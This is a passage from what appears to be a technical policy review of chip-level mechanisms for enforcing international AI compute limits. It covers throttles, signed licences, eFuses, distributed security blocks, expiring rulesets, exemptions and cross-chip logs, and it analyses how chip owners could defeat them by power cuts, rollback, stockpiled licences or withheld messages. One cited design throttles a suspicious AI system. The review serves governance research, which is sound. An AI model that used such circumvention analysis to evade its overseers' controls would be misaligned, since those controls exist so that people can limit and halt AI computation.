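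The importance of the doubling depends on the treaty's purpose. Over a longer period, the reset helps the owner much less, reducing the time needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP from 282 days to about 263. A single counter that resets would probably be adequate if the treaty is meant only to slow the growth of the total. If it is meant to prevent long uninterrupted training runs, the reset makes the rule ineffective.

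Rounding is more dangerous in a cumulative budget, because errors stay in the total permanently. Suppose a chip counts in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP and rounds each job down. An owner could split a training run into jobs slightly smaller than one unit, and the counter would stay at zero. Rounding each job up prevents this but overcounts the usage of anyone with many small jobs. The enforcer can avoid both problems by carrying the remainder from one job to the next, but then coarse units save no memory. For a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP, the count of units takes 37 bits and the remainder takes 50, for the same total of 87 bits as before.

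## Chip designs for speed caps and usage budgets

In theory, a speed cap needs no memory and a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 87 bits, which is trivial for a chip with billions of transistors. But the chip's owner can cut its power, which erases most of a processor's memory. The kinds of memory that survive are slow to write, wear out, or let the chip write each bit only once. The published designs differ mainly in what they store in each kind of memory. Researchers have tested one set of speed throttles in a software simulation, and the other designs exist only as descriptions.

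### Circuits that slow a chip down

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) describes four circuits that slow a chip while it is working. The Princeton team designed them to slow an AI system that has started to behave suspiciously, without shutting down everything else on the chip. They did not have treaties in mind. They simulated Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, running inference calculations typical of three language models, but did not test training.

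The four circuits restrict the flow of data and do not change the arithmetic units. Three act on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that all the chip's cores share. One closes off part of the cache, another delays each request to it, and the third limits how often it can reply. The fourth circuit limits how many sections of its own fast memory a core can use at once. The table lists how many flip-flops (circuits that hold one bit) each one needs. It also lists how much performance falls when the chip keeps one eighth of the resource or, for the delay, when requests take eight times as long.

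| Throttle | Added flip-flops | Loss while processing a prompt | Loss while generating an answer | Cycles to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | 5,120 | 80% | 3% | about 80,000 |
| L2 cache delay | 10,680 | 3% | 80% | – |
| L2 cache reply rate | 10,400 | 66% | 19% | 5,000 to 7,000 |
| Access to a core's own memory | none | 63% | 17% | about 5,000 |

Even 80,000 cycles take only about 57 microseconds at the A100's clock rate of 1.41 billion cycles a second. (The paper prints 50 milliseconds, which looks like a slip.)

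Nearly all of the added memory holds waiting data. The delay and reply-rate circuits each use 10,240 flip-flops for this data, in 40 buffers of 256 bits. The counters that enforce the limit take 440 bits in the delay circuit and 160 in the reply-rate circuit, a token bucket that holds a single token. A rate cap does need some memory in practice, because a circuit can measure a rate only by counting events over a short interval. But an owner gains almost nothing by erasing the count, since the next interval begins at once.

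The speed setting is more sensitive to power loss than the usage count. If a chip starts at full speed and slows down only on command, cutting the power removes the cap until the chip receives the command again. For a treaty, chips should start at the slow setting by default and require authorization to run faster.

The simulation is useful evidence of how much hardware such circuits need, but it provides little evidence of how well they would enforce a limit in FLOP/s. The same throttle can remove 80 per cent of the performance in one phase of inference and 3 per cent in the other, so no setting corresponds to a fixed speed. The flip-flop counts also exclude the circuit that checks who may change the setting. Ma and colleagues leave open whether the trigger comes from a detector on the chip or from an outside authority, whose message the chip would have to authenticate. They assume that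 nobody can alter the chip's hardware.

A slower clock would suit a treaty better. A chip can do only a fixed number of operations per cycle, so halving the clock rate of its cores halves its top speed for every kind of work. Graphics processors already have circuits that change their clock rates to save power. Ma and colleagues set clock throttles aside because throttling also slows programs unrelated to AI, but a cap of the form u(t) ≤ c is meant to apply to all programs.

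### Offline licensing

Most proposals for a budget on a chip build on offline licensing, which two US research organisations put forward in January 2024. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, wrote of "operating licenses" for chips in data centres. The RAND Corporation published a working paper on the idea, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp and colleagues. The chip checks each licence itself, so it needs no network connection. Al Ramiah and colleagues would allow people to carry the requests and renewals on physical media.

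*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) summarises the RAND scheme as three components: the licence, a meter that counts the work, and a throttle that acts when the allowance runs out. The meter could count, among other things, running time, energy, arithmetic operations, or the volume of data that moves to memory or to other chips. Because these quantities reveal different things, a policy language would have to name the quantity as well as the limit. Traffic between chips, for example, is a sign of training or inference spread over several of them, while energy shows only how busy a chip is. Using several meters would also make tampering harder, because the chip could check whether their readings agree.

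### A licence that counts down, step by step

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out the simplest version that might run on chips already in use. This design is much less ambitious than the guarantee-processor proposal, whose lead author is also James Petrie. It needs only new firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, and either lets the chip run or stops it.

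The meter counts clock cycles. Every AI chip can count them, they are close to running time, and a chip probably has several clocks that it can compare to detect tampering. A licence is a small file with the number of cycles it allows, the identity of one chip, a licence number and a regulator's digital signature. The chip then works as follows:

1. When it starts up, or when its allowance runs out, it looks in its memory for a licence.
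2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for instance), and that the signature is genuine.
3. If no licence passes, it reports an error and does no computing.
4. If one passes, it permanently records the licence number and then adds the allowance to its balance.
5. While it runs, it subtracts the cycles it uses. At zero it stops and goes back to the first step.

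The chip's identity prevents one licence from unlocking thousands of chips, and the rising number prevents an owner from loading the same licence again and again. If the power fails halfway through the fourth step, the owner loses a licence. Reversing the order within that step would instead leave a moment when the chip had the allowance but no record of its source.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, that lasts about 588,000 seconds, or just under a week. An H100 at full speed could do roughly 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP in that time with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as much with 8-bit numbers. It could also use up the licence while doing nothing useful. A cycle limit therefore caps FLOP without measuring it. To enforce a FLOP budget this way, a regulator would have to assume that every cycle does the maximum work, which penalises owners whose programs spend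 much of their time waiting for data.

The check for a reasonable allowance limits how much one mistaken or forged licence can authorise. *Resourced Authority (2026)*, a theoretical model of how an authority might allocate resources to AI agents, has a stronger version. A signed licence carries a budget and an end date, and the hardware sets a maximum that the budget can never exceed. This maximum is a stateless cap on each licence, so the chip can check it without any record of the past. A thief with the signing key could still issue licence after licence, so the key has to be kept safe.

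Petrie suggests that several regulators could hold separate keys, with perhaps two thirds of them having to sign each licence. That would suit rival states, but the chip manufacturer signs each version of the firmware, and anyone with its key could sign a version that ignores licences. An old version with a flaw is also a danger while any chip still accepts it. The trusted code base of this small mechanism therefore includes the manufacturer's whole process for writing, testing and signing firmware.

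### How many licences the fuses can record

The record of used licences has to survive a power cut, and the owner must not be able to change it. Ordinary flash memory keeps its data without power, but an owner can often write to it from outside. Even if the chip signs the record, the owner can copy an early version and put it back later, which is called rollback.

Petrie proposes using spare eFuses, which are tiny links that the chip can blow but never repair. AI chips may already use eFuses to store the oldest firmware version they will accept. Each new licence must blow at least one more fuse, because otherwise the record would not change. A chip with n spare fuses can therefore record at most n licences, whatever encoding the designer chooses.

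Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. With 100 fuses and licences of 10¹⁵ cycles, a chip running continuously would use up its last fuse in under two years. With ten fuses, this would take 68 days. Larger licences would make the fuses last longer, but to cover five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days with 100 fuses, or six months with ten. A regulator who wanted to stop a ten-fuse chip in an emergency might then have to wait up to six months for its current licence to run out.

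Restarts also use up fuses. The balance changes more than a billion times a second, too often for fuses to record, so Petrie's chip keeps it in ordinary memory, which is erased when the power goes off. After every restart, the owner loses the rest of the current licence and needs another fuse. A chip with ten fuses that restarted once a month would be useless after ten months, however little work it had done.

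Petrie also outlines a version for chips with no suitable permanent memory. The chip would generate a request containing random data each time it started, and the regulator would sign an answer to that request. An old answer would not match the new request, so the chip would not need to record past licences. However, the chip and the regulator would have to exchange messages at every start.

### Why the direction of counting matters

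A usage budget can count up from zero to the limit or down from the limit to zero. The two are equivalent until the chip loses power and the counter resets to zero, which restores the full budget if it counts up and leaves none if it counts down. Counting down is therefore safe without permanent memory for the main counter, although losing the remaining balance is a nuisance for the owner.

For a balance that counts down, let G be the total of all licences the chip has accepted, w the work it has done and a its current balance. The following always holds:

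w + a ≤ G

A new licence adds the same amount to a and to G. Work moves an amount from a to w. A power cut sets a to zero, which can only reduce a + w. So a + w never exceeds G, and since a is never negative, the work never exceeds the total the regulator has granted.

A chip can also store the amount used, r, and allow further work while r stays below a fixed budget B. If a power cut erases r, the chip behaves as if no work had been done, and the owner can use another B. After k power cuts, total use can reach (k + 1) × B. A chip that stores the remaining balance instead stops when that balance is erased.

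A chip that counts down still needs some permanent memory, because the method works only if the chip never accepts the same licence twice. However, the permanent record shrinks from a number that changes with every operation to one entry per licence. Counting down also protects only against erasure. If a designer saved the balance in rewritable memory so that owners would not lose it at each restart, an owner could copy the memory when the balance was high and restore it when the balance was low.

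Some rules need a permanent total. An inspector might want to know how much a chip has computed in its lifetime, and a balance cannot provide that. O'Gara and colleagues discuss monotonic counters for this purpose, which can rise but never fall and keep their value without power. Flash memory could hold the value, but it is slow to write and wears out if updated too often. They suggest saving the count at intervals, such as once an hour, with a capacitor holding enough energy to save it again when the power fails.

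An attacker might time a power cut to interrupt that last write. The designer can cover any unrecorded use by adding an hour's maximum use to the count at every start, which is about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for an H100. Saving the count hourly for five years takes about 44,000 writes, so fuses would not work here. O'Gara and colleagues consider them practical only for rare events such as activating a licence.

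O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset the debugging counters on current chips, so these counters would not work for either kind of budget without changes. A secure version would have to allow resets only under agreed conditions, such as when a new licence arrives.

### Thousands of separate balances

The firmware design checks one balance in one place, so a single successful attack there could let the chip run without permission. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each with its own balance. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or data routing, and halts it when the block's balance reaches zero. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

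Every balance starts at zero when the chip powers on. To get a licence, a block generates a nonce, a number used only once, and sends it out through the chip's owner. The authority signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks the signature before it adds the allowance. A power cut erases both the balance and the nonce. The next nonce will be different, so old licences won't match it, and the block needs no record of past licences and no fuses.

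This works because the nonce is a random 128-bit number. Petrie assumes that authorities might issue 36 trillion licences, which is about enough for a million chips with 10,000 blocks each if every block needs two licences a day for five years. The chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is then about 10⁻²⁵.

The blocks are small because the designer can wire the authority's public key into the circuit. The chip contains no secret worth stealing, since a public key can only check signatures, not create them. A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, and a source of random numbers takes fewer than 100. Petrie estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, at four transistors per gate. Ten thousand blocks would take up 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

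Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget. An attacker can get information from a circuit's power use or disrupt the circuit with brief voltage changes. Experience with smart cards and payment terminals suggests that protecting against these attacks takes considerable area. Even if each block doubled in size, the blocks together would take up only about 1 per cent of the chip, so the objection seems to concern design effort more than cost. It becomes serious if a full set of defences makes the blocks many times larger.

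The distributed balances also change what a budget means. Each block subtracts one for every operation of the function it controls, so a block on a busy route runs out sooner than one on a quiet route. The chip then gives faulty results or stops, even if most blocks still have allowance left. This is adequate for an off-switch, but a treaty limit in FLOP would require converting the chip's total into thousands of local allowances, and the right conversion depends on the program.

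Owners of isolated data centres may also worry that a chip could leak secrets in its requests. Petrie estimates that each request would send out roughly 10 kilobytes of nonces, equivalent to about 600 blocks sending 16 bytes each. With 10,000 blocks, it would send 160 kilobytes. Encrypted data looks just like these random numbers, so the owner could not tell from the message alone whether it also contained secrets.

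### Blocks that do not rely on random numbers

It is hard to verify that a random number generator is unpredictable, and an attacker who could predict a nonce could prepare for it. Petrie therefore describes a variant that builds the nonce from the block's identity and a counter of licences used. The counter consists of antifuses, which begin as open circuits and become permanent connections when the chip applies a high voltage. One licence a day for five years requires 1,825 bits, which he rounds up to 2,000.

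That is far more than the tens or hundreds of spare bits in the firmware design. Each block needs its own set, so the chip would need 20 million antifuses if all 10,000 blocks used this variant. The high voltage would probably come from a source outside the block, which an attacker might be able to disable.

Two other variants guard against public-key cryptography being broken, for example by a future quantum computer. One stores a secret 256-bit key in each block. In the other, which uses no cryptography, the block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and the block requests 50 of them at random positions for each licence. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper could know at most half of the secret, and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in the next reply. That would take around 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one attempt per second.

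A hundred monthly licences is 40 more than five years requires. The extra licences allow for restarts, because every power cut erases the balance and makes the block request another 50 bits. This design doesn't count past licences, but its supply of them is finite, like the supply of spare fuses. Petrie recommends combining several variants on one chip so that a single flaw cannot unlock everything. For a treaty, this advantage has to be weighed against the need for rival states to examine more designs.

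### Who keeps the running total

In both of Petrie's designs, the chip stores only its remaining allowance. The authority's records hold the total since the start of an agreement, which is the sum of the licences it has issued. A treaty body could enforce a budget of B by refusing to sign more licences once that sum reached B, so the chips would not need a counter large enough for the whole budget.

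The sum is an upper limit on the work, because power cuts destroy part of what the authority has granted. A restart at a random moment wastes half a licence on average. The authority cannot safely replace the lost part on request, since an owner could use up a licence, cut the power and claim that most of it was lost. Short licences keep the waste small, but the firmware design needs a fuse for each one. The 2025 design uses random nonces instead, which is its main practical advantage for a chip that restarts often.

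The throttle can also undermine the total. According to Ansari, chips in RAND's scheme would fall back to 1 per cent of their performance when a licence expired. That would nearly stop a single chip, but 10,000 H100s at 1 per cent would still do about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. In 116 days they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training runs, and the authority's records would not include any of this work.

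A designer could have the chip count the work it does at slow speed after its licence runs out, and subtract that debt from the next licence. But the debt is a total that counts up, so a power cut would erase it. It is simpler to stop the chip completely, or to choose a slow speed low enough that the agreement can ignore the work. Either way, the policy language must state what happens when the licence reaches zero, because "stop" and "slow down" are different rules.

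### What exists so far

The table compares the designs, assuming that a licence for a security block lasts one day and that the block works once per cycle.

| Design | Permanent memory | Memory that a power cut erases | After a power cut | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache and memory throttles | None for the count | 0 to 10,680 bits per throttle | Speed depends on the start-up setting | Simulated |
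| Firmware licence | One fuse per licence | About 50 bits | Chip stops until it has a new licence | Described |
| Security blocks with random nonces | None for past licences | About 180 bits per block | Chip stops until it has new licences | Described |
| Security blocks with a licence counter | About 2,000 bits per block | About 50 bits per block | Chip stops until it has new licences | Described |
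| Lifetime total with hourly saving | The total | Up to an hour's use | Recent use disappears unless the chip adds a margin | Described |

Ansari sorts proposals into four levels of readiness. He places on-chip metering, hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing on the third, "requires R&D", for proposals that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. The rating applies to both security blocks and guarantee processors. A guarantee processor is easier to enclose than security blocks, which lie exposed across the chip, but it creates a single point of failure that security blocks avoid. Adapting the counters on present chips would be cheapest, but Ansari considers it the weakest option against a determined opponent. He suggests it for domestic regulation of cooperative companies and favours enclosed processors for international agreements.

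Petrie was more optimistic about firmware in April 2024, estimating three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version. Two years later there was still no working prototype, but the estimate may still have been right, since only a chip manufacturer can sign the firmware and no law requires one to try. Without a prototype, basic facts are missing. Nvidia's public description of the H100 confirms that the chip rejects old firmware, which implies some protected permanent memory, but Petrie could not establish how much of it is free. The amount of free memory determines whether a firmware licence would work for a few months or for the life of the chip.

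## Designs for permissions that expire and for exemptions

The licences in Petrie's firmware and security-block designs expire after a set amount of work. A permission can also expire on a set date, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would let a treaty body issue either kind. In both cases, the authority halts a chip by signing no further permissions. The two kinds differ in how long an owner can keep computing after the authority stops signing.

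### An end date needs a trusted clock

To enforce an end date, a chip has to keep time, even through months in storage without mains power. According to *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo with an early outline of the guarantee processor, the chip needs a real-time clock inside the tamper-detecting enclosure, defences against attacks on the clock, and its own power source. The memo suggests batteries, or supplying power during shipment, as is done for refrigerated goods.

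The memo also mentions signed timestamps as an input, but these cannot replace the clock. A genuine message dated 1 March proves only that today is 1 March or later, whereas an expiry rule needs proof that the end date has not passed. An owner could keep a permission from expiring by withholding newer timestamps from the chip. The chip could send a nonce for the authority to sign together with the time, but it would still have to measure how long ago it sent the request.

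If the battery dies, the safest rule is to treat every dated permission as expired until the authority supplies the time again. A balance of remaining usage that starts at zero after a power cut works on the same principle.

### Unused work can be saved up

A count of clock cycles needs no battery, because there is nothing to count while the chip is off. But the permission also doesn't run down during that time. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that an operator could secretly leave chips idle to save up running time. An owner can also stockpile the licences themselves, as Petrie (2024) describes for the firmware design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*.

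An owner could save up licences for a large amount of computation. Petrie's example licence lasts just under a week. Suppose a regulator sends each of 10,000 H100s one licence a week for 18 weeks, while the owner leaves the chips idle. If the regulator then becomes suspicious and stops signing licences, the owner still has enough to run every chip at full speed for about four months and pass 10²⁶ FLOP. Each chip accepts the saved licences as long as the owner loads them in order.

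None of this breaks a cumulative budget, because the regulator granted all that work. It does defeat the licence as an off-switch.

The proposed remedy is a usage report. Before issuing more licences, the regulator would require a signed report from the chip showing that it has used the earlier ones. If each chip may hold one licence in use and one in reserve, the 10,000 chips can do at most about 10²⁵ FLOP after the regulator stops issuing licences. An owner might say that some chips are lost and cannot report, but those chips would get no further licences. A drawback is that the reports reveal how busy each chip has been.

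In the security-block design, a licence works only with the block's current nonce, so old licence files are useless. An owner could still load one licence after another and accumulate an unused balance while the power stays on. A maximum balance, which would be a stateless cap on a number the block already stores, would limit this.

### A licence with both a budget and a window

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) gives the most detailed format for a licence with both an allowance and an end date. In its model, the people affected by an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks) contribute towards either letting it run or stopping it, and the result determines whether it gets a licence for the next period. The licence has four fields: the model it covers, a budget, a window with a start and an end, and a policy. The device halts when the budget runs out or the window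 closes, whichever comes first.

In the model, people decide on licences in a slow loop that runs once per period and needs communication with the device, while the chip meters each piece of work in a fast loop that never waits for a network. The budget must therefore be in a unit that hardware can count, such as FLOP, running time or tokens (the fragments of text that language models process). Renewal is easier than a first grant in the model, since an agent needs less net support to continue than to start. This requires one bit of memory to record whether the agent was authorised last period, which the authority can store instead of the chip.

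Nobody has built an AI chip licence with both a work budget and an expiry date. The combination is attractive because the budget would still limit the work if an attacker stopped the clock, and any licences the owner saved up would still expire.

| Permission ends | What the chip needs | If the chip stands idle | How long an owner can wait before using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a date | A trusted clock | The permission runs down | Until the date |
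| After an amount of work | A meter | The permission keeps its full value | Indefinitely, unless the authority requires usage reports |
| At whichever comes first | Both | The permission runs down | Until the date |

The authority can deliver several months' licences to a remote site in one visit, because the start of each licence's window prevents the owner from using them all at once. But the authority then cannot turn the chips off during those months, because it cannot take back a licence that the owner already has.

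### How long a ruleset should last

Rulesets can expire too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic scheme for rival states. Every guarantee processor would contain, from assembly, the public keys of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs. All of them would have to sign each new ruleset. The ruleset would specify a lifetime, for example three months, which the chip's clock would count down. If the owner has not installed a newer ruleset by then, the chip would lock down or fall back on a restrictive baseline ruleset.

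Without a forced update, owners could keep the rules they prefer. Aarne and Petrie considered letting owners report which version their chips run, with retaliation against those who haven't updated. But even if a chip can't go back to an older version, a state could delay installing the new one until its rivals had done so, and would then be the only one still able to break the new rules.

Petrie and Aarne describe a variant in which each licence names the oldest version it will work with. A chip with an older version stops, so the authority can force an update through its ordinary licences.

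When permissions have a short lifetime, new rules apply sooner, but owners have to renew more often. The table shows the worst case, in which the owner renews just before the authority changes the rules. It assumes the same 10,000 chips at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| Lifetime | Renewals per year | Longest time under the old rules | Work possible in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 365 | 1 day | 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
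| 1 week | 52 | 1 week | 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 30 days | 12 | 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 90 days | 4 | 90 days | 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

If the new rule were the 10²⁴ ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, only daily renewal would stop a cluster of this size from exceeding it in the meantime. A three-month lifetime looks far too long for an emergency, though it may be adequate for routine corrections. Aarne and Petrie suggest about one month for the first versions, when bugs are likely, and longer lifetimes once the firmware is stable. They would shorten the lifetimes again if fast AI development required frequent rule changes.

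Outages limit how short a licence's term can be. In the security-block paper, Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection or deliver licences by satellite or on storage devices. Frequent renewal is also awkward for data centres that keep their networks isolated. Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so that licences can enter and no secrets can leave by the same route. A diode suits dated rulesets and numbered licences, but not licences tied to a nonce, because the chip first has to send the nonce out.

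If a 90-day licence also had a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP per chip, the 10,000 chips could perform at most 10²⁴ FLOP before they needed another signature. A busy owner would use up the budget in 28 hours and have to renew almost daily, while an owner who used the chips lightly would renew four times a year.

### Extensions when the approvers disagree

If every approver has to sign each new ruleset, one refusal could shut down the world's AI chips when the old ruleset expires. Aarne and Petrie consider this especially dangerous if the approver has found a way around the rules on its own chips, because its refusal would disable only its rivals' chips. They would therefore let some of the approvers extend the current ruleset without changing it.

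Extensions can also be abused. Suppose all the approvers agree on stricter rules after new evidence of danger. One of them then secretly signs an extension of the old ruleset and uses it in some of its data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists.

No choice of threshold solves both problems. Let n be the number of approvers and k the number of signatures an extension needs. Any k approvers can keep the old rules in force, and any n − k + 1 can let them lapse by refusing to sign. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so raising k makes secret extensions harder but shutdowns easier. With three approvers and k = 1, a single state can cheat with a secret extension, but shutting the system down takes all three. With k = 3, one state can shut it down. With k = 2, any two states can secretly extend the rules or shut the system down without the third's consent.

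Aarne and Petrie discuss two further safeguards. Chips could prove remotely which version they run, although a state might hide some chips in a secret data centre and claim they were lost in transit. Alternatively, each approver's signing key could be held in a guarantee processor that would number or date everything it signs and would not sign two conflicting extensions. This would apply a stateful rule to the signers, but the details remain a research problem. Petrie and Aarne note that proving a state has not signed something would probably require evidence from every device that holds its key.

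If the baseline ruleset that applies after expiry allowed most uses other than research and development, expiry would be bearable and extensions might be unnecessary. But Aarne and Petrie expect that major states would not accept an indefinite halt to their frontier research, and they consider a baseline ruleset very hard to build into early versions. Its level is also difficult to choose, because a generous baseline leaves little to govern and a very strict one is hardly better than a lockdown.

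Voluntary commitments can also expire. Petrie and colleagues suggest that states renew them well before they do. If a state misses the early renewal date, its rivals get some warning while the state's chips are still bound.

### Why a missing grant can stop a chip

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten survey include kill switches. An owner can block an order to stop, so Petrie's security blocks work as a deadman's switch. The chip soon stops without new licences, and the owner cannot forge the signatures on them.

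The same reasoning applies to every exemption. Let M be all the genuine messages that authorities have issued for a chip. The owner decides which of them the chip receives, so it sees some subset S. Let P(S) be the work it then allows. Withholding messages gains the owner nothing if the rules satisfy this condition:

S ⊆ M ⇒ P(S) ⊆ P(M)

The condition is that an extra message may add permissions but must never remove any. An exemption that starts when evidence arrives meets this condition. Drafters would have to reword an exemption that lasts until bad news arrives, because that message would remove a permission.

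| Treaty clause | How an owner could defeat it | Version a chip can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt until the authority revokes the certificate | Block the revocation | Exempt while the certificate is less than 30 days old |
| Exempt unless an inspector objects | Block the objection | Exempt once an inspector has signed |
| Exempt for the duration of an emergency | Block the notice that the emergency is over | Exempt until the date in the signed emergency notice |
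| Exempt if no other cluster is connected | Hide the connection | Exempt while the guarantee processor limits all outside traffic |

The condition applies only to messages delivered through the owner. An alarm from a tamper sensor may remove permissions because the signal never leaves the enclosure.

Permissions that expire can also lapse by accident. A broken connection that blocks renewal would stop a hospital's chips just as a decision to punish the hospital would. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, all the chips would eventually stop for good, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions. Chandra and colleagues want a halt to begin a pause and a review with due process, rather than act as an instant kill switch.

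### Small clusters and signed workloads

Petrie and colleagues justify exempting small clusters by arguing that people with bad intentions can always get some unrestricted computing power, so rules for very small amounts would burden everyone else and achieve little. Aarne and Petrie would set the exemption's size to match what these people could get anyway, such as a small cluster of consumer chips. Scher and colleagues draw the line at 16 H100s, hardware that cost about $500,000 in 2025.

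The chips must confirm both the number of chips in their cluster and the limit on its outside bandwidth, because otherwise many "small" clusters could work as one large one. Five of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey include limits on bandwidth or delay. Even a tight limit would not rule out a "mixture of experts", in which several neural networks each handle some of the inputs and need little communication with each other. Petrie and colleagues admit that a chip could not detect whether the network it is training is a complete system or one expert in a larger one. They expect that dividing a system into smaller experts would reduce its performance, so the size limit would still have some effect if negotiators set it low enough.

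Petrie and colleagues propose an exemption for signed workloads that covers commonly run simulations as well as AI models. If authorities signed most popular models, most inference chips could work under the baseline ruleset without a licence, and only developers would need to apply for one. The chip would need little memory for this because its owner could store the signature elsewhere and present it with the program.

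A simulation is useful only if its input data can vary, but some programs treat their input as instructions, which makes it difficult to limit what a signature covers. A signature on a general mathematics package would exempt almost anything an owner chose to compute with it. The authority would have to examine what each program could do with any permitted input before signing.

Designers of an exemption also have to decide whether the approval can end. Petrie and colleagues warn against irrevocable approval of models, because people may discover a model's dangers long after its release. They also note that states able to approve their own workloads could undermine international rules. An approval with an end date avoids the first danger but requires a clock and renewals. Permanent approval seems reasonable for a weather simulation but would be reckless for a capable AI model.

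### A ban with exceptions added later

Aarne and Petrie describe a ratchet, a scheme in which rules can only become more permissive. It needs no expiry dates or forced updates, because owners will install any update that gives them more options. It also protects owners from later rules that might be abusive.

They imagine using it after a major AI incident that convinced governments of the danger but left its extent uncertain. The first ruleset would ban all work above a moderate FLOP threshold, and the approvers would then add exceptions for particular kinds of work. Restricted chips might go first to data centres that run approved models. After a general pause, research would move to them gradually as the exceptions grew.

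The weakness is that nobody can tighten the rules again. If the first version fails to block something it should have blocked, owners have no reason to install the correction. Better algorithms could also make work below the original threshold dangerous. Aarne and Petrie suggest pressuring owners indirectly, by having research chips share advanced models only with chips that can prove they have a later version. Owners who wanted those models would then have to install the update.

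A treaty could combine the two approaches by letting loosening updates last indefinitely and setting an end date for every ruleset that permits large training runs. Mistakes in the permanent updates would then concern only work that the approvers had judged harmless.

### An exempt simulation on a chip with a budget

None of these designs specifies how an exemption combines with a budget. Suppose a chip is licensed for 10²¹ FLOP in one month, and its owner has used 7 × 10²⁰. The owner then starts a medical simulation that an authority has signed as exempt. It needs 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a week at full speed.

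If the simulation counts against the monthly budget, the chip stops halfway through, after 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The exemption is then useful only if it was meant solely to lift some other restriction, such as a speed cap. If the simulation does not count against the budget, it finishes and the owner keeps the remaining 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP for other work, but a mistake in the signed program could allow unlimited computing. A better rule gives the exemption its own allowance and end date, in the same format as the licence that Chandra and colleagues describe.

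Now suppose the exemption ends when the simulation has done 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The policy language could choose among four outcomes:

- **Stop at once.** This is the simplest rule, but the owner may lose several days' work unless the chip allows time to save it.
- **Let the job finish.** An owner could then start an enormous job a minute before the deadline, so this is safe only if the exemption also limits the amount of work.
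- **Charge the rest to the monthly budget.** The remaining 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP fit into the 3 × 10²⁰ still available, and the simulation finishes.
- **Charge the whole job to the monthly budget.** The total jumps at the deadline from 7 × 10²⁰ to 11 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is over the limit.

If the language retroactively charges the whole job, no chip can enforce the budget. Even if the chip had correctly allowed every step, the passage of time would cause a violation that the chip could not prevent. A language for chips should therefore exclude retroactive charges.

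Charging only the rest seems the fairest choice, and it is still easy to write down. Let a be the ordinary balance with end date T, and let e be the exempt balance with end date Tₑ. For each short piece of work of size x, the guarantee processor does the following:

1. If the piece belongs to the signed program, will finish by Tₑ, and x ≤ e, allow it and subtract x from e.
2. Otherwise, if it will finish by T and x ≤ a, allow it and subtract x from a.
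3. Otherwise, save the job's progress and stop it.

This design needs one more balance and one more date than an ordinary licence, but the test in step 1 adds more to the trusted code base. A chip may run several programs at once, and the guarantee processor has to attribute all work to the right one. If an owner can pass off a training run as the signed simulation, the chip will charge it to the wrong balance. Negotiators could avoid that code by reserving whole chips for exempt work, so that each chip needs only one balance.

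## Counting one total across many chips

Reserving whole chips for one kind of work keeps each counter simple, but the legal totals apply to models that developers train on thousands of chips. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to figures collected in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). If the chips shared the work equally, each did about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The total was almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but each chip's counter would have recorded less than a thousandth of that threshold.

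Adding up every counter in the data centre doesn't help much, because the sum includes inference and work on other models. Inspectors then depend on the developer's account of which work belonged to which model. Petrie and Aarne note that a developer could claim that 80 per cent of a data centre is serving users when all of it is training one model, or could present the stages of one long training run as several unrelated runs. They therefore propose a count that follows the data instead of staying with the chip, but the scheme has not been implemented.

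### A log that travels with the data

In their design, a component called the interlock sits on the only path for data into and out of the AI chip. It works with the guarantee processor and has access to a running count of the chip's own operations. The procedure is as follows:

1. At the start, the chip is off long enough to lose any stored data, and then powers on again.
2. The interlock creates a new session number for itself and sets that session's count to zero.
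3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock puts its whole log in front of the data. The log lists every session it knows about, with a count for each.
4. When data arrives, the interlock reads the log that came with it. It adds any sessions missing from its own log, and where both logs list the same session, it keeps the higher count.

Let L(s) be the count that a chip holds for session s, and M(s) the count in the arriving log, with zero for any session a log doesn't list. For every session, the interlock then sets:

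L(s) ← max(L(s), M(s))

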